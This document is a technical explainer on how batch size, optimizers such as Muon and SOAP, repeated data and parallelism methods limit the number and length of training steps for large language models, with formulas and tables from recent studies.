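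The branching method has a weakness late in a run. Schaipp quotes a loss formula from Epoch AI under which loss falls by about 0.012 between 20 and 22 billion tokens, but by less than 0.0002 between 500 and 502 billion. The test's tolerance of 0.01 is similar to the early improvement and about sixty times the late one. Late in training, a batch can therefore pass the test without making any progress, and it fails only if it makes the loss noticeably worse. The later measurements probably reflect training stability more than data efficiency.

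The levelling off is also hard to reconcile with a power law. Merrill and colleagues tried to connect the two but left the question open. They assumed that the best fixed batch size is the average of the limit over the run. If the limit keeps growing as the square root of the tokens seen, the average is two thirds of the final value, so it also grows as the square root, with an exponent close to the measured ones. If the limit stays flat after a certain point, the average eventually flattens too, and more data no longer allows larger batches.

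Some indirect evidence favours a roughly constant limit after the early phase. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived a formula for the loss that treats the ratio of gradient noise to gradient size as constant throughout training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula closely matched the measured loss after an initial period, under several schedules for the batch size and learning rate. This fit does not prove that the ratio is constant, because the formula's other constants can compensate for a slow change in it.

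### The revisions of 2026

In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. Zhou and colleagues objected to the tradeoff curve in January 2026 because the loss curves for small and large batches crossed in the constant phase, which the tradeoff curve does not allow.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the 2018 curve with one in three parts, which they fitted to models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters. For very large batches, the new curve has the same shape as the old one, and each addition of data saves fewer steps. As the batch gets smaller, the data needed falls to a minimum, then rises in proportion to the number of steps as the batch approaches the smallest one that can reach the target loss.

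The crossing exaggerates the disadvantage of small batches in a finished model. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, measured how much the loss improved when the learning rate fell over the last fifth of a run. The improvement was generally larger for small batches, as expected if the lower learning rate removes noise that small batches leave behind. Comparing batch sizes before the learning rate falls misses this improvement.

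Even after the learning rate had fallen, the lowest-loss batch size in their runs was well above the smallest they tried, and it grew with data:

lowest-loss batch size ∝ N^0.145 × D^0.46

Here N is the number of parameters. Ten times the data makes the best batch 2.9 times as large, and ten times the parameters makes it 40% larger. Bergsma and colleagues found that model size had no effect, but that may be only approximately true. Ajroldi and colleagues tested the formula on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit, and the predictions were off by 22% on average.

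Schaipp derives the lowest-loss batch size from the loss formula with separate terms for batch size and steps, whose exponents are β and γ. With a fixed data budget D, a larger batch reduces the batch-size term but increases the steps term. Minimizing their sum gives

lowest-loss batch size ∝ D^(γ ÷ (β + γ))

and the fitted exponent is 0.566. The batch-size term does not shrink with more steps, so this formula also has a smallest batch that can reach a given loss, like the one from Zhou and colleagues. Schaipp's formula also reproduces the result that the tradeoff between batch size and steps depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

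In practice, the batch size does not need to be exactly optimal. Schaipp estimates that any batch size within a roughly fourfold range around the optimum wastes at most 5% of the computation. This estimate required a separate fit for each model size and amount of data, because the general formula predicted the loss poorly for the smallest and largest amounts of data. The general formula also put the lowest achievable loss at about zero, which cannot be right because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty.

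Exponents for the lowest-loss batch size vary from 0.38 to 0.57, partly because researchers fit the data in different ways. Ajroldi and colleagues obtained 0.46 by fitting the best batch sizes directly. Schaipp applied the loss formula to runs from the same OpenEuroLLM project and found an exponent slightly above 0.566.

The critical batch size also depends on the training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which the best loss varied by less than 0.001 between batches of 0.26 million and 1 million tokens, and by less than 0.004 when the range included 2 million. For that amount of data, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a 20% batch size of 0.8 million tokens and predicts that a batch of 2 million needs about 50% more data. By Epoch AI's loss formula, a loss difference of 0.004 is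 equivalent to changing the amount of data by only about 2%. A formula fitted to one optimizer and set of training choices can therefore greatly overestimate how much extra data large batches need under another.

### Extrapolating to 30 trillion tokens

Zhang and colleagues published their law as

20% batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

The formula takes D in millions of tokens and gives the batch size in sequences of 512 tokens. It matches the prediction that Zhang and colleagues list, 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens, only with these units. For a run on 30 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of about 75,000 sequences, or 38 million tokens, so the run takes about 800,000 steps. If 30 trillion is what an efficient small-batch run would need, the 20% of extra data brings the total to about 950,000 steps. Bergsma and colleagues read both D and the result as tokens, which gives a batch of 49 million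 tokens and about 600,000 steps for 30 trillion tokens.

The largest run behind this law used 24.6 billion tokens, so applying it to 30 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of about 1,200. Bergsma and colleagues compared at least six batch sizes on up to 140 billion tokens, which is still about 200 times less than 30 trillion. The table compares the formulas near the measurements and far beyond them.

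| Quantity | Formula from | At 25 billion tokens | At 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical batch size | Bergsma and colleagues | 6.1 million | 163 million |
| 20% batch size | Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million | 38 million |
| 20% batch size | Bergsma and colleagues, divided by five | 1.2 million | 33 million |
| Lowest-loss batch size | Bergsma and colleagues | 0.6 million | 9 million |
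| Lowest-loss batch size | Schaipp | 0.5 million | 28 million |

The estimates of each quantity agree well at 25 billion tokens. At 30 trillion tokens, the two estimates of the lowest-loss batch size differ by a factor of three, and Schaipp's estimate is almost as large as the 20% batch size.

Small changes in a fit have large effects when it is extrapolated this far. Schaipp fitted a simple power law to the best batch sizes from one large set of runs, then refitted it without the largest data budget for each model. The exponent fell from 0.584 to 0.468, which lowers the predicted best batch size for 30 trillion tokens of training data from 35 million tokens to 13 million. Zhang and colleagues also fitted laws for the batch sizes that require 10% and 50% extra data, with exponents of 0.48 and 0.44. At 30 trillion tokens, the 10% law predicts a batch of 41 million tokens and the 50% law predicts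 30 million. These predictions are inconsistent, because allowing more extra data cannot reduce the largest permitted batch.

For a run of 30 trillion tokens, the measurements therefore support a batch of roughly 10 to 40 million tokens if the developer wants to waste little data. A developer willing to use twice the minimum data could perhaps go above 100 million. If the limit levels off as it did in OLMo, these figures are too high, and the efficient batch size might stay below 20 million tokens however much data the run uses. A better optimizer could raise it.

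### Published batch sizes

Some published runs used much smaller batches than the formulas allow. The original 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Merrill and colleagues give its default batch size as 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens, which means about 1.9 million steps. The law from Zhang and colleagues gives a 20% batch size of 15 million tokens for the same amount of data, and the branching measurements levelled off at a similar value. The published code for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model uses a batch size of 4.2 million tokens.

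In their 2026 experiments with models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 designs, Zhou and colleagues used a standard batch of 4 million tokens for runs of about 500 billion tokens. This is much closer to the 5.6 million that the formula gives.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a rule in 2024 that predicts the best batch size from the total training compute C:

batch size in tokens = 0.292 × C^0.3271

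This rule gives two runs with the same compute the same batch size, even if one trains a large model on little data and the other a small model on a lot. Bergsma and colleagues found that, for a range of modern model sizes, the rule generally gives values between their lowest-loss and critical batch sizes. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, it gives a batch size of 67 million tokens, so training takes about 450,000 steps.

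Developers also have reasons to depart from any such formula. Ajroldi and colleagues note that the batch size with the lowest loss is often too small to fully use modern chips, so developers commonly choose a larger one for speed. But a developer with few chips saves little time with a very large batch, because the chips have to process it in several rounds before each update.

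## Methods that reduce the number of steps

Changing the training method can sometimes lower a run's minimum number of steps, which adding chips cannot do. Developers can increase the batch size during the run, or use an optimizer that corrects for the unequal curvature that slows plain gradient descent. A shortage of new training text, however, favors smaller batches and more steps.

### Growing the batch during training

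Because the critical batch size rises during a run, a fixed batch wastes data early, wastes time late, or does some of both.

Merrill and colleagues trained the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters using a growing batch. The batch started at 4.2 million tokens and doubled after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens of training, in line with their branching measurements. At each doubling they also raised the learning rate by a factor of √2. The run covered 608 billion tokens, plus a final stage of 50 billion in which the learning rate fell to zero. Two other runs kept the batch size fixed. The step counts in the table follow from the batch sizes.

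| Batch size (million tokens) | Steps | Steps saved | Loss before final stage | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 throughout | 157,000 | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4.2, rising to 16.8 | 89,000 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 throughout | 39,000 | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss but did slightly worse than the small batch on a set of question-answering tasks. Differences this small between single runs could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that taking 43% fewer steps did not make the model noticeably worse.

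A fixed large batch looks even better for a developer who wants to finish training quickly. The growing-batch run spent 45% of its steps on the first quarter of the data, when its batch was smallest. According to Epoch AI's loss formula, the large-batch run would need about 23% more data to match the growing-batch run's final loss, but would still take only about half as many steps. This is a rough estimate, because the formula comes from other models.

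Increasing the batch size during training mainly saves data. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters switched from a small batch to a large one partway through training, and its loss soon matched that of a run that used the large batch from the start. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a run that started with a batch of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled it whenever progress slowed, up to 7.8 million. This run nearly matched one that used the 7.8-million-token batch throughout, while training on about a quarter as many tokens in total. The number of steps fell by a much smaller proportion, if at all, because the early batches were so small.

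McCandlish and colleagues attributed the growth of the limit to the shrinking average gradient. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) attributes it to the noise, which grew in its experiments as the parameters moved away from their starting values. Either change raises the ratio of noise to gradient, and both may happen at once.

### Replacing learning-rate decay

Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end so that the noise averages out over many small steps. A larger batch also reduces noise, but in fewer steps. In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) worked out how to trade a lower learning rate for a larger batch.

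If steps are short enough that the gradient hardly changes between them, two steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η/2 and batch size B move the parameters about as far as one step with learning rate η and batch size 2B. Both average over 2B examples, so they contain the same noise. Halving the learning rate therefore has nearly the same effect as doubling the batch size, but doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to get through the same data.

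Adam needs a correction because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. When a gradient is mostly noise, doubling the batch size makes the gradient smaller by a factor of √2, so the update becomes larger by the same factor. Seesaw therefore divides the learning rate by √2 and doubles the batch size wherever an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate.

The number of steps Seesaw can remove depends on the learning rate schedule it replaces. The new number of steps is the old number multiplied by the ratio of the average learning rate to the peak learning rate. For a learning rate that falls along a quarter of a cosine wave, this ratio is 2/π, so Seesaw can remove at most 36% of the steps. For a warmup-stable-decay schedule that stays constant for 80% of the run and then falls linearly to zero, the limit is only 10%.

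Meterez and colleagues tested Seesaw on models with 150 million, 300 million and 600 million parameters, starting near the 20% batch size for each. It removed about 36% of the steps, and the final losses were within 0.001 of those from the cosine schedule. When they started the smallest model at four times that batch size, Seesaw's loss was 0.01 worse, and the gap widened at still larger batches. At those sizes, noise no longer dominates the gradient, so the correction for Adam is wrong. More fundamentally, an optimizer that rescales its updates to a standard length keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum until the learning rate falls, however exact the gradient is. Seesaw is therefore of little use to a developer who already trains with very large batches.

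The same analysis casts doubt on the rule Merrill and colleagues used, which raises the learning rate each time the batch size doubles. According to Meterez and colleagues, this eventually makes training unstable. In their tests, even quadrupling the batch at an unchanged learning rate gave worse results than ordinary learning-rate decay. The OLMo run had only two doublings, and its schedule was already lowering the learning rate, so it provides little evidence about longer sequences of doublings.

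### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Adam gives each parameter its own step size. This evens out the curvature if each steep or shallow direction corresponds to a single parameter, but usually these directions involve many parameters.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Suppose a layer has four weights and this gradient:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
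| Row 2 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

The matrix is the sum of two patterns, whose strengths are its singular values. In the first, with a strength of 10, all four weights change in the same direction. In the second, with a strength of 0.1, the two weights on the diagonal change in one direction and the other two change in the opposite direction. Without its memory of earlier steps, Adam would divide each entry by its own size and produce four ones, so the weak pattern would disappear from the update.

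Muon, an optimizer from 2024, gives both patterns a strength of 1, which in this example produces ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It first updates a running average of the gradients. It then applies a Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications that pushes all singular values of this average towards 1 without computing them. Finally, it rescales the result and subtracts it from the weights.

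The older optimizer Shampoo does something similar with two extra matrices. With G for the gradient of a layer,

L = running average of G Gᵀ

R = running average of Gᵀ G

update = L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

L records which combinations of rows tend to have large gradients, and R does the same for columns. The update shrinks these combinations and enlarges the others. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo without memory gives exactly the same update as Muon. SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam by rotating the gradient so that its axes line up with the main directions of L and R, applying Adam, and rotating the result back.

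All three methods make long moves in directions where the gradient is weak. With a small batch, much of the gradient in these directions is noise, so amplifying it helps little. The slope estimate is more accurate with a large batch, so the benefit should be greatest at large batch sizes, as in the simple quadratic model that Zhang, Li and colleagues studied in 2019.

### Comparisons with AdamW

The usual baseline is AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. Researchers often report a method's speedup, which is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the method needs. If both use the same batch size, this is also the ratio of their step counts.

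Early results suggested that the gains fade as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), the speedup never exceeded 1.4, and for Muon and SOAP it fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes much of such declines to poorly chosen hyperparameters. With suitable rules for setting the learning rate and weight decay, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size. These runs used batches of only 0.12 million tokens, so they may understate the gain at realistic batch sizes.

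Longer training does not seem to remove the advantage either. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports speedups of 1.4 to 1.7 times for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times for SOAP, and these stay roughly constant as small models train on more data.

The evidence on how batch size affects Muon's advantage over AdamW is less consistent. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that, at 1 billion parameters, the extra data AdamW needed compared with Muon stayed constant or grew as the batch grew. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), the gap between the two narrowed at the largest batches for a model with 320 million parameters.

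The best large-scale evidence comes from Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active on each token, on 1 trillion tokens. Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million, in roughly half as many steps, apart from an initial phase with smaller batches. Muon's average test score was higher than AdamW's in coding (63.5 versus 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 versus 84.0).

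They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. Muon with 75 million tokens per batch scored about as well as AdamW with 25 million, or slightly better. For this amount of data, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 56 million tokens and predicts that tripling the batch from 25 million would require about 60% more data. In other runs at this model size, Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

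These results do not isolate the effect of the optimizer. The Muon runs with larger batches started with a small batch and increased it, while the AdamW runs they were compared with did not. Khona and colleagues also used a rule to carry the learning rate over from AdamW instead of tuning it separately for each optimizer. Most of the parameters also belonged to experts, sub-networks that each process only a small share of the tokens. In the larger model, each token went to 6 of 512 experts, so an average expert received about 0.6 million tokens from a batch of 50 million. A model that uses all its parameters on every token might tolerate large batches less well.

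Fewer steps save time only if each step stays short. For a model with 760 million parameters, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that a step took 15% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 130% longer with SOAP. SOAP's extra time would cancel its whole advantage. A variant of SOAP took only 17% longer than AdamW and had almost the same loss as SOAP. The optimizer's computation does not increase with the batch size, so it takes a smaller share of each step when each chip processes many tokens. Khona and colleagues also divided this computation among GPUs by giving each one complete layers to update.

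SOAP needed a further change for large batches. To save time, its standard version recalculates the main directions of L and R only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient. In a model with 8 billion parameters, these outdated directions made training diverge. Recalculating them at every step with the current gradient prevented the divergence but required more computation.

### How many steps better curvature information could save

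Muon and SOAP use only rough information about curvature, one layer at a time. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many steps a much more accurate method could save.

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. On the earlier two-parameter example, it reaches the minimum in one step, while gradient descent needed 116 to come close. But a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and there Newton's method may go uphill. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this. The Gauss–Newton matrix includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, but is calculated as if those outputs changed linearly with the parameters. For the loss used in language models, the resulting curvature is never negative.

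For a model with 150 million parameters, this matrix has more than 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. Abreu and colleagues instead simplified the training problem at each step, using a linear model and a quadratic loss. They minimized the simplified loss with Muon, then searched along the line from the current weights to the solution for the best distance to move. The table shows how many steps each method took to reach a loss of 3.25, with batches so large that larger ones would have saved few or no steps. All runs started from a model trained briefly with AdamW.

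| Method | Batch (million tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 40 | about 860 |
| SOAP | 240 | 292 |
| Gauss–Newton, each layer separately | 120 | 78 |
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 | 54 |

Full Gauss–Newton took 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. Most of this gain remained when the method ignored how layers affect one another, which is encouraging because practical optimizers also treat layers separately. The advantage appeared only at large batches. When every run had 3 billion tokens, SOAP did about as well as Gauss–Newton with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, which leave about 20 steps, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW stayed above 4.4.

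The method does not make training faster, because each of the 54 steps contains a long sequence of smaller ones. Muon processed the batch in pieces of 0.13 million tokens, so a batch of 240 million tokens required about 1,800 updates in a row, and the full run took almost 100,000. Shortening the run would require a way to compute nearly the same step in parallel. The possible gain for large models is also uncertain, since the experiments stopped at 150 million parameters.

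### Repeated data favours smaller batches

Most of these measurements assume that the model sees new text throughout training. If good text runs short, developers have to repeat it, and a model that sees the same text many times may memorize it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied the best batch size for training on repeated text, assuming at first that computation and time were unlimited.

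Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. The best batch size was about 64 sequences, or 0.26 million tokens, for all three models. With the largest model, the loss on new text was 2.977 at this batch size and 3.124 at 512 sequences. DeepSeek's rule gives a batch size of 1.2 million tokens for the same amount of computation.

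The noise of small batches probably helps by making it harder for a model to memorize its training text. Late in training, the run with batches of 512 sequences had a lower loss on the repeated text than the run with batches of 64, but a higher loss on new text. Batches of 16 had enough noise but were too small, because they took four times as many steps per pass as batches of 64, and the extra steps led to more memorization.

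Other protections against memorization can partly replace the noise of small batches. Min cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same parameters to represent tokens at the model's input and output, and applied weight decay to those parameters. With these changes, the best batch size for the two smaller models doubled to 128 sequences. Min also tried other ways to get the benefit of small batches while keeping many GPUs busy, such as adding artificial noise to large batches, but none helped as clearly or consistently.

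Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The best result would require about 214 passes with batches of 6.3 million tokens, or 340 million steps. At an optimistic 2.1 seconds per step, the run would take 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. Min calls these figures illustrative, because the model is almost 50 times larger than any in the experiments and the dataset is more than 3,000 times larger.

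No developer would wait that long, and the best batch size depends on the deadline. The model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with a large batch on 64 GPUs when there was time for 8,000 steps, but with a smaller batch on 16 GPUs when there was time for 32,000. Short runs are therefore still possible when text is scarce, but shortening the run lowers the model's quality more, and beyond some point a developer who repeats data cannot compensate for less training time by enlarging the batch.

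### Steps and time saved by AI agents

AI research agents have cut the number of steps and the training time needed to reach a fixed quality, though only for a very small model. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program that trains a model with 50 million parameters on one GPU in 10 minutes and 761 steps. The agents could change the model, the optimizer and the training schedule, and could run up to 100 experiments per search. The new model had to meet a quality threshold slightly less strict than the original program's result.

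| Search method | Fewest steps | Shortest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 761 | 600 |
| Automatic tuning without a language model | 753 | 510 |
| Best agent system with Claude Opus 5 | 267 | 210 |
| Best agent system with GPT-6 Astra | 302 | 240 |

Separate searches produced the results for steps and time. The rules limited memory and computation per token but not the batch size, so larger batches may account for part of the reduction in steps. Larger batches are less likely to explain the shorter times, because a single GPU has to process a larger batch by itself. Automatic tuning of a fixed list of settings achieved much less, which suggests that the agents' changes to the program itself mattered.

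Chen and colleagues then retrained some of the winning programs for an hour to see whether the gains would last. In 30 minutes, two programs from the search for shorter times reached levels of quality that took the original program about 42 and 46 minutes, saving 28.5% and 34.5% of the time. Two programs from the search for fewer steps saved 30% and 40% of the steps at the 30-minute mark. By the end of the hour, however, the original program was ahead of all four. The agents had tuned their learning-rate schedules to a ten-minute run, and in one of the faster programs the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes. Developers would have to adjust these schedules for longer runs, and nobody has yet tested whether the agents' other changes save steps in a model thousands of times larger.

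## How a step is divided among chips and how short it can be

Once the batch is as large as it can usefully be, extra chips can shorten a run only by shortening each step. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips take 6 seconds to train a 200-billion-parameter model on a batch of 20 million tokens. Ten times as many chips would cut this to 0.6 seconds if they could share the batch perfectly, but they must also exchange data, and some operations must run one after another.

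### Four ways to divide a step

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) reduce each layer to two multiplications by large weight matrices, because these account for most of the arithmetic. Each token is represented by a list of numbers called activations, with w numbers between layers and h inside a layer. A model with L layers has 2 × L × w × h parameters. With 100 layers, w = 16,000 and h = 64,000, it has 205 billion parameters, close to the number in the example.

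In data parallelism, copies of the model process different parts of the batch and then add up their gradients. The usual procedure for this, an all-reduce, has two stages. With four copies, each is assigned a different quarter of the gradient. In the first stage, each copy receives the other three versions of its quarter and adds them to its own. In the second, it receives the three other finished quarters. Each copy receives a total of 1.5 numbers per parameter, and this approaches two as the number of copies grows.

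That amount barely depends on the number of copies, but more copies leave less time for the exchange. A chip that holds a fiftieth of the example model receives about 8 billion numbers per step. At two bytes each, this takes a third of a second over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. Chips can do much of the exchange during the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while those of earlier layers are still being computed. A third of a second fits easily within a 6-second step, but it is more than half of a 0.6-second step, and all the chips must wait for any part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computation. The batch size also limits data parallelism, because each additional copy needs some tokens to process.

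Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among chips. Each output of the first matrix in a layer is a sum of 16,000 products. If two chips each hold half of the weights, each can add up 8,000 products, and then they must combine their sums before the next operation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, chips have to combine results after every one or two matrix multiplications, more often than in any other method. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only among chips with very fast connections, such as the eight GPUs that NVIDIA's NVLink typically joined in 2024.

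Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips its own layers. Only the activations at the boundaries between groups have to travel, which is little data, but a group has nothing to do until the previous one passes something on. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into microbatches and sending them through one after another. With P groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

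idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

Eight groups of chips are idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. If each group holds four separate sets of layers instead of one, eight microbatches leave the chips idle only 18% of the time, but the activations cross the network about four times as often. A schedule from 2024 eliminates the idle time by postponing the gradients of the weights, which no other group needs, and computing them in the gaps. This takes about twice the memory and at least 2P − 1 microbatches. Pipeline parallelism therefore draws on the same limited supply of tokens as data parallelism. It also cannot use more groups than the model has layers.

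Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so a token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts and then on to the next layer. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips wait for it to finish. The number of experts limits how many chips this method can use. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch, which leaves its chips with small matrices to multiply.

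### Why developers combine methods

The table gives the communication formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, where n is the number of ways a method divides the work, B is the batch size and i is the number of separate sets of layers in each pipeline group. The last column shows the results for the example model with i = 1 and n = 64. The result in the last row is for a model of the same shape with 64 experts.

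| Method | Numbers sent across the network per step | Example, 64-way split (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 × parameters × (n − 1) | 26 |
| Tensor | about 8 × B × L × √(w × h × n), for large n | 4,100 |
| Pipeline | 2 × B × w × (n × i − 1) | 40 |
| Expert | 2 × B × w × (L − 1) × (n − 1) ÷ n | 62 |

Tensor parallelism requires by far the most communication between chips, but the amount grows only with the square root of n. Doubling n increases communication by 41% for tensor parallelism and by about 100% for data or pipeline parallelism.

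Combining methods reduces overhead because their overheads add up while the numbers of chips multiply. Suppose three methods each add one unit of overhead for every way they divide the work. Using one method to occupy 4,096 chips would add 4,096 units, while dividing the work 16 ways with each of the three would occupy the same number of chips and add 48. With the real overheads, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the best degrees of data and pipeline parallelism grow as the fourth root of the number of chips, and the best degree of tensor parallelism as the square root. A cluster 16 times as large should therefore have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline groups and four times as much tensor parallelism.

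The total communication then doubles. If the network is the bottleneck, 16 times as many chips have 16 times the bandwidth and move twice the data, so the step takes one-eighth as long and utilization halves. Adding chips still shortens the step, but increases the chip-hours it uses.

The best mix of parallelism methods also depends on the bottleneck. In the simulations, tensor parallelism did well when chips were short of memory bandwidth, because it can cut a matrix in two directions. Data parallelism did well when network latency was the bottleneck, because it incurs that delay only twice per step, while tensor parallelism incurs it several times per layer.

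The training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. It used 64 copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline groups with eight-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Each copy received 65,536 tokens of the 4.2-million-token batch, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it processed in 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens. Tensor parallelism reduced the larger side of each weight matrix from 49,152 to 6,144, so each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by the activations of 2,048 tokens, which takes about a millisecond.

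### Why small pieces leave chips waiting

To multiply two matrices, a chip has to read them from its memory and write back the result. For square matrices with d rows and columns, Epoch AI counts about 2d³ arithmetic operations but only 3d² numbers to read or write. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data.

NVIDIA's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications per second with 8-bit numbers, each followed by an addition. Its memory moves 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a job must therefore do at least 299 multiplications for every byte it moves. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ multiplications and moves 3d² bytes, which is d ÷ 3 multiplications per byte, so d must be at least about 900.

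| Rows and columns | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Memory traffic (microseconds) | Highest possible utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 46 | 11.5 | 100% |
| 1,792 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 100% |
| 896 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 448 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 224 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |

Real chips fall behind sooner, because every matrix multiplication also has a fixed start-up delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor, however small the matrices were. If the delay on an H100 is similar, the matrices need about 1,650 rows and columns for the arithmetic to take as long as the delay.

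The network imposes a similar condition. For a chip that holds d × d weights under tensor parallelism, the arithmetic shrinks with d² but the data it receives from other chips shrinks only with d. The two take equally long when

d = 4 × multiplications per second ÷ (3 × numbers received per second)

For an H100 with 8-bit numbers, d is about 3,000 over NVLink, which carries 450 gigabytes per second, and about 27,000 over a link between machines that carries 50 gigabytes per second. Tensor parallelism could divide each matrix of the example model among more than 100 chips at NVLink speed before communication took longer than computation, but it could not efficiently use even two chips at the slower speed.

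The number of chips that share fast links is therefore an important input, and it has grown since 2024. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs with NVLink, up from the usual eight, so tensor parallelism can spread across many more GPUs before it has to use slower links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated an extreme version, in which NVLink joins any number of H100s. They found that greatly extending the range in which large clusters stay efficient required both faster links and lower latency.

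### The minimum time per step

A developer can always get more total bandwidth by buying more chips and links, even if utilization falls, but this does not reduce latency. An operation that needs the result of the previous one has to wait for it, and each operation takes a few microseconds however little work it contains.

In the simplified model, a token goes through two multiplications per layer in the forward pass. The backward pass has four per layer, but only two of them form part of the chain, because the gradients of the weights can be calculated alongside. This gives

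minimum time per step = 4 × layers × latency per operation

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds per operation to cover the start-up delay of a multiplication and the communication that follows it. A single message between machines takes about 1 microsecond, and an all-reduce among eight GPUs over NVLink takes about 10 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs 400 operations, so the minimum step time is 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. This minimum does not depend on the batch size, and it depends on the number of parameters only because larger models tend to have more layers.

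The 6-second step in the example is about 1,700 times as long as this minimum of 3.6 milliseconds. If utilization stayed at 40%, doing the step's arithmetic in the minimum time would take 17 million chips, but utilization would fall long before a cluster reached that size. For today's steps, bandwidth is a much more immediate problem than latency.

A step this short also uses chips very inefficiently. A pipeline with one layer per group needs about two microbatches per layer, or 200 here, to keep its chips busy. Each group does six multiplications for each microbatch, two forward and four backward. That makes 1,200 multiplications of at least 9 microseconds each, so the shortest efficient step takes 10.8 milliseconds, three times the minimum.

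Some of the assumptions are optimistic. The simplified model calculates attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, in parallel with the two large multiplications. Many transformers calculate it before them, which lengthens the chain. The formula also leaves out the update and the final exchange of gradients between copies. Epoch AI notes that in a common all-reduce method, latency grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, although other network layouts can avoid this.

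One way the minimum time could be lowered is with a shallower model, since halving the number of layers halves the time. In a well-known set of models from 2022, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the number of layers grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. That rule gives about 99 layers for 200 billion parameters. They found little research on how much quality a wide, shallow model would lose.

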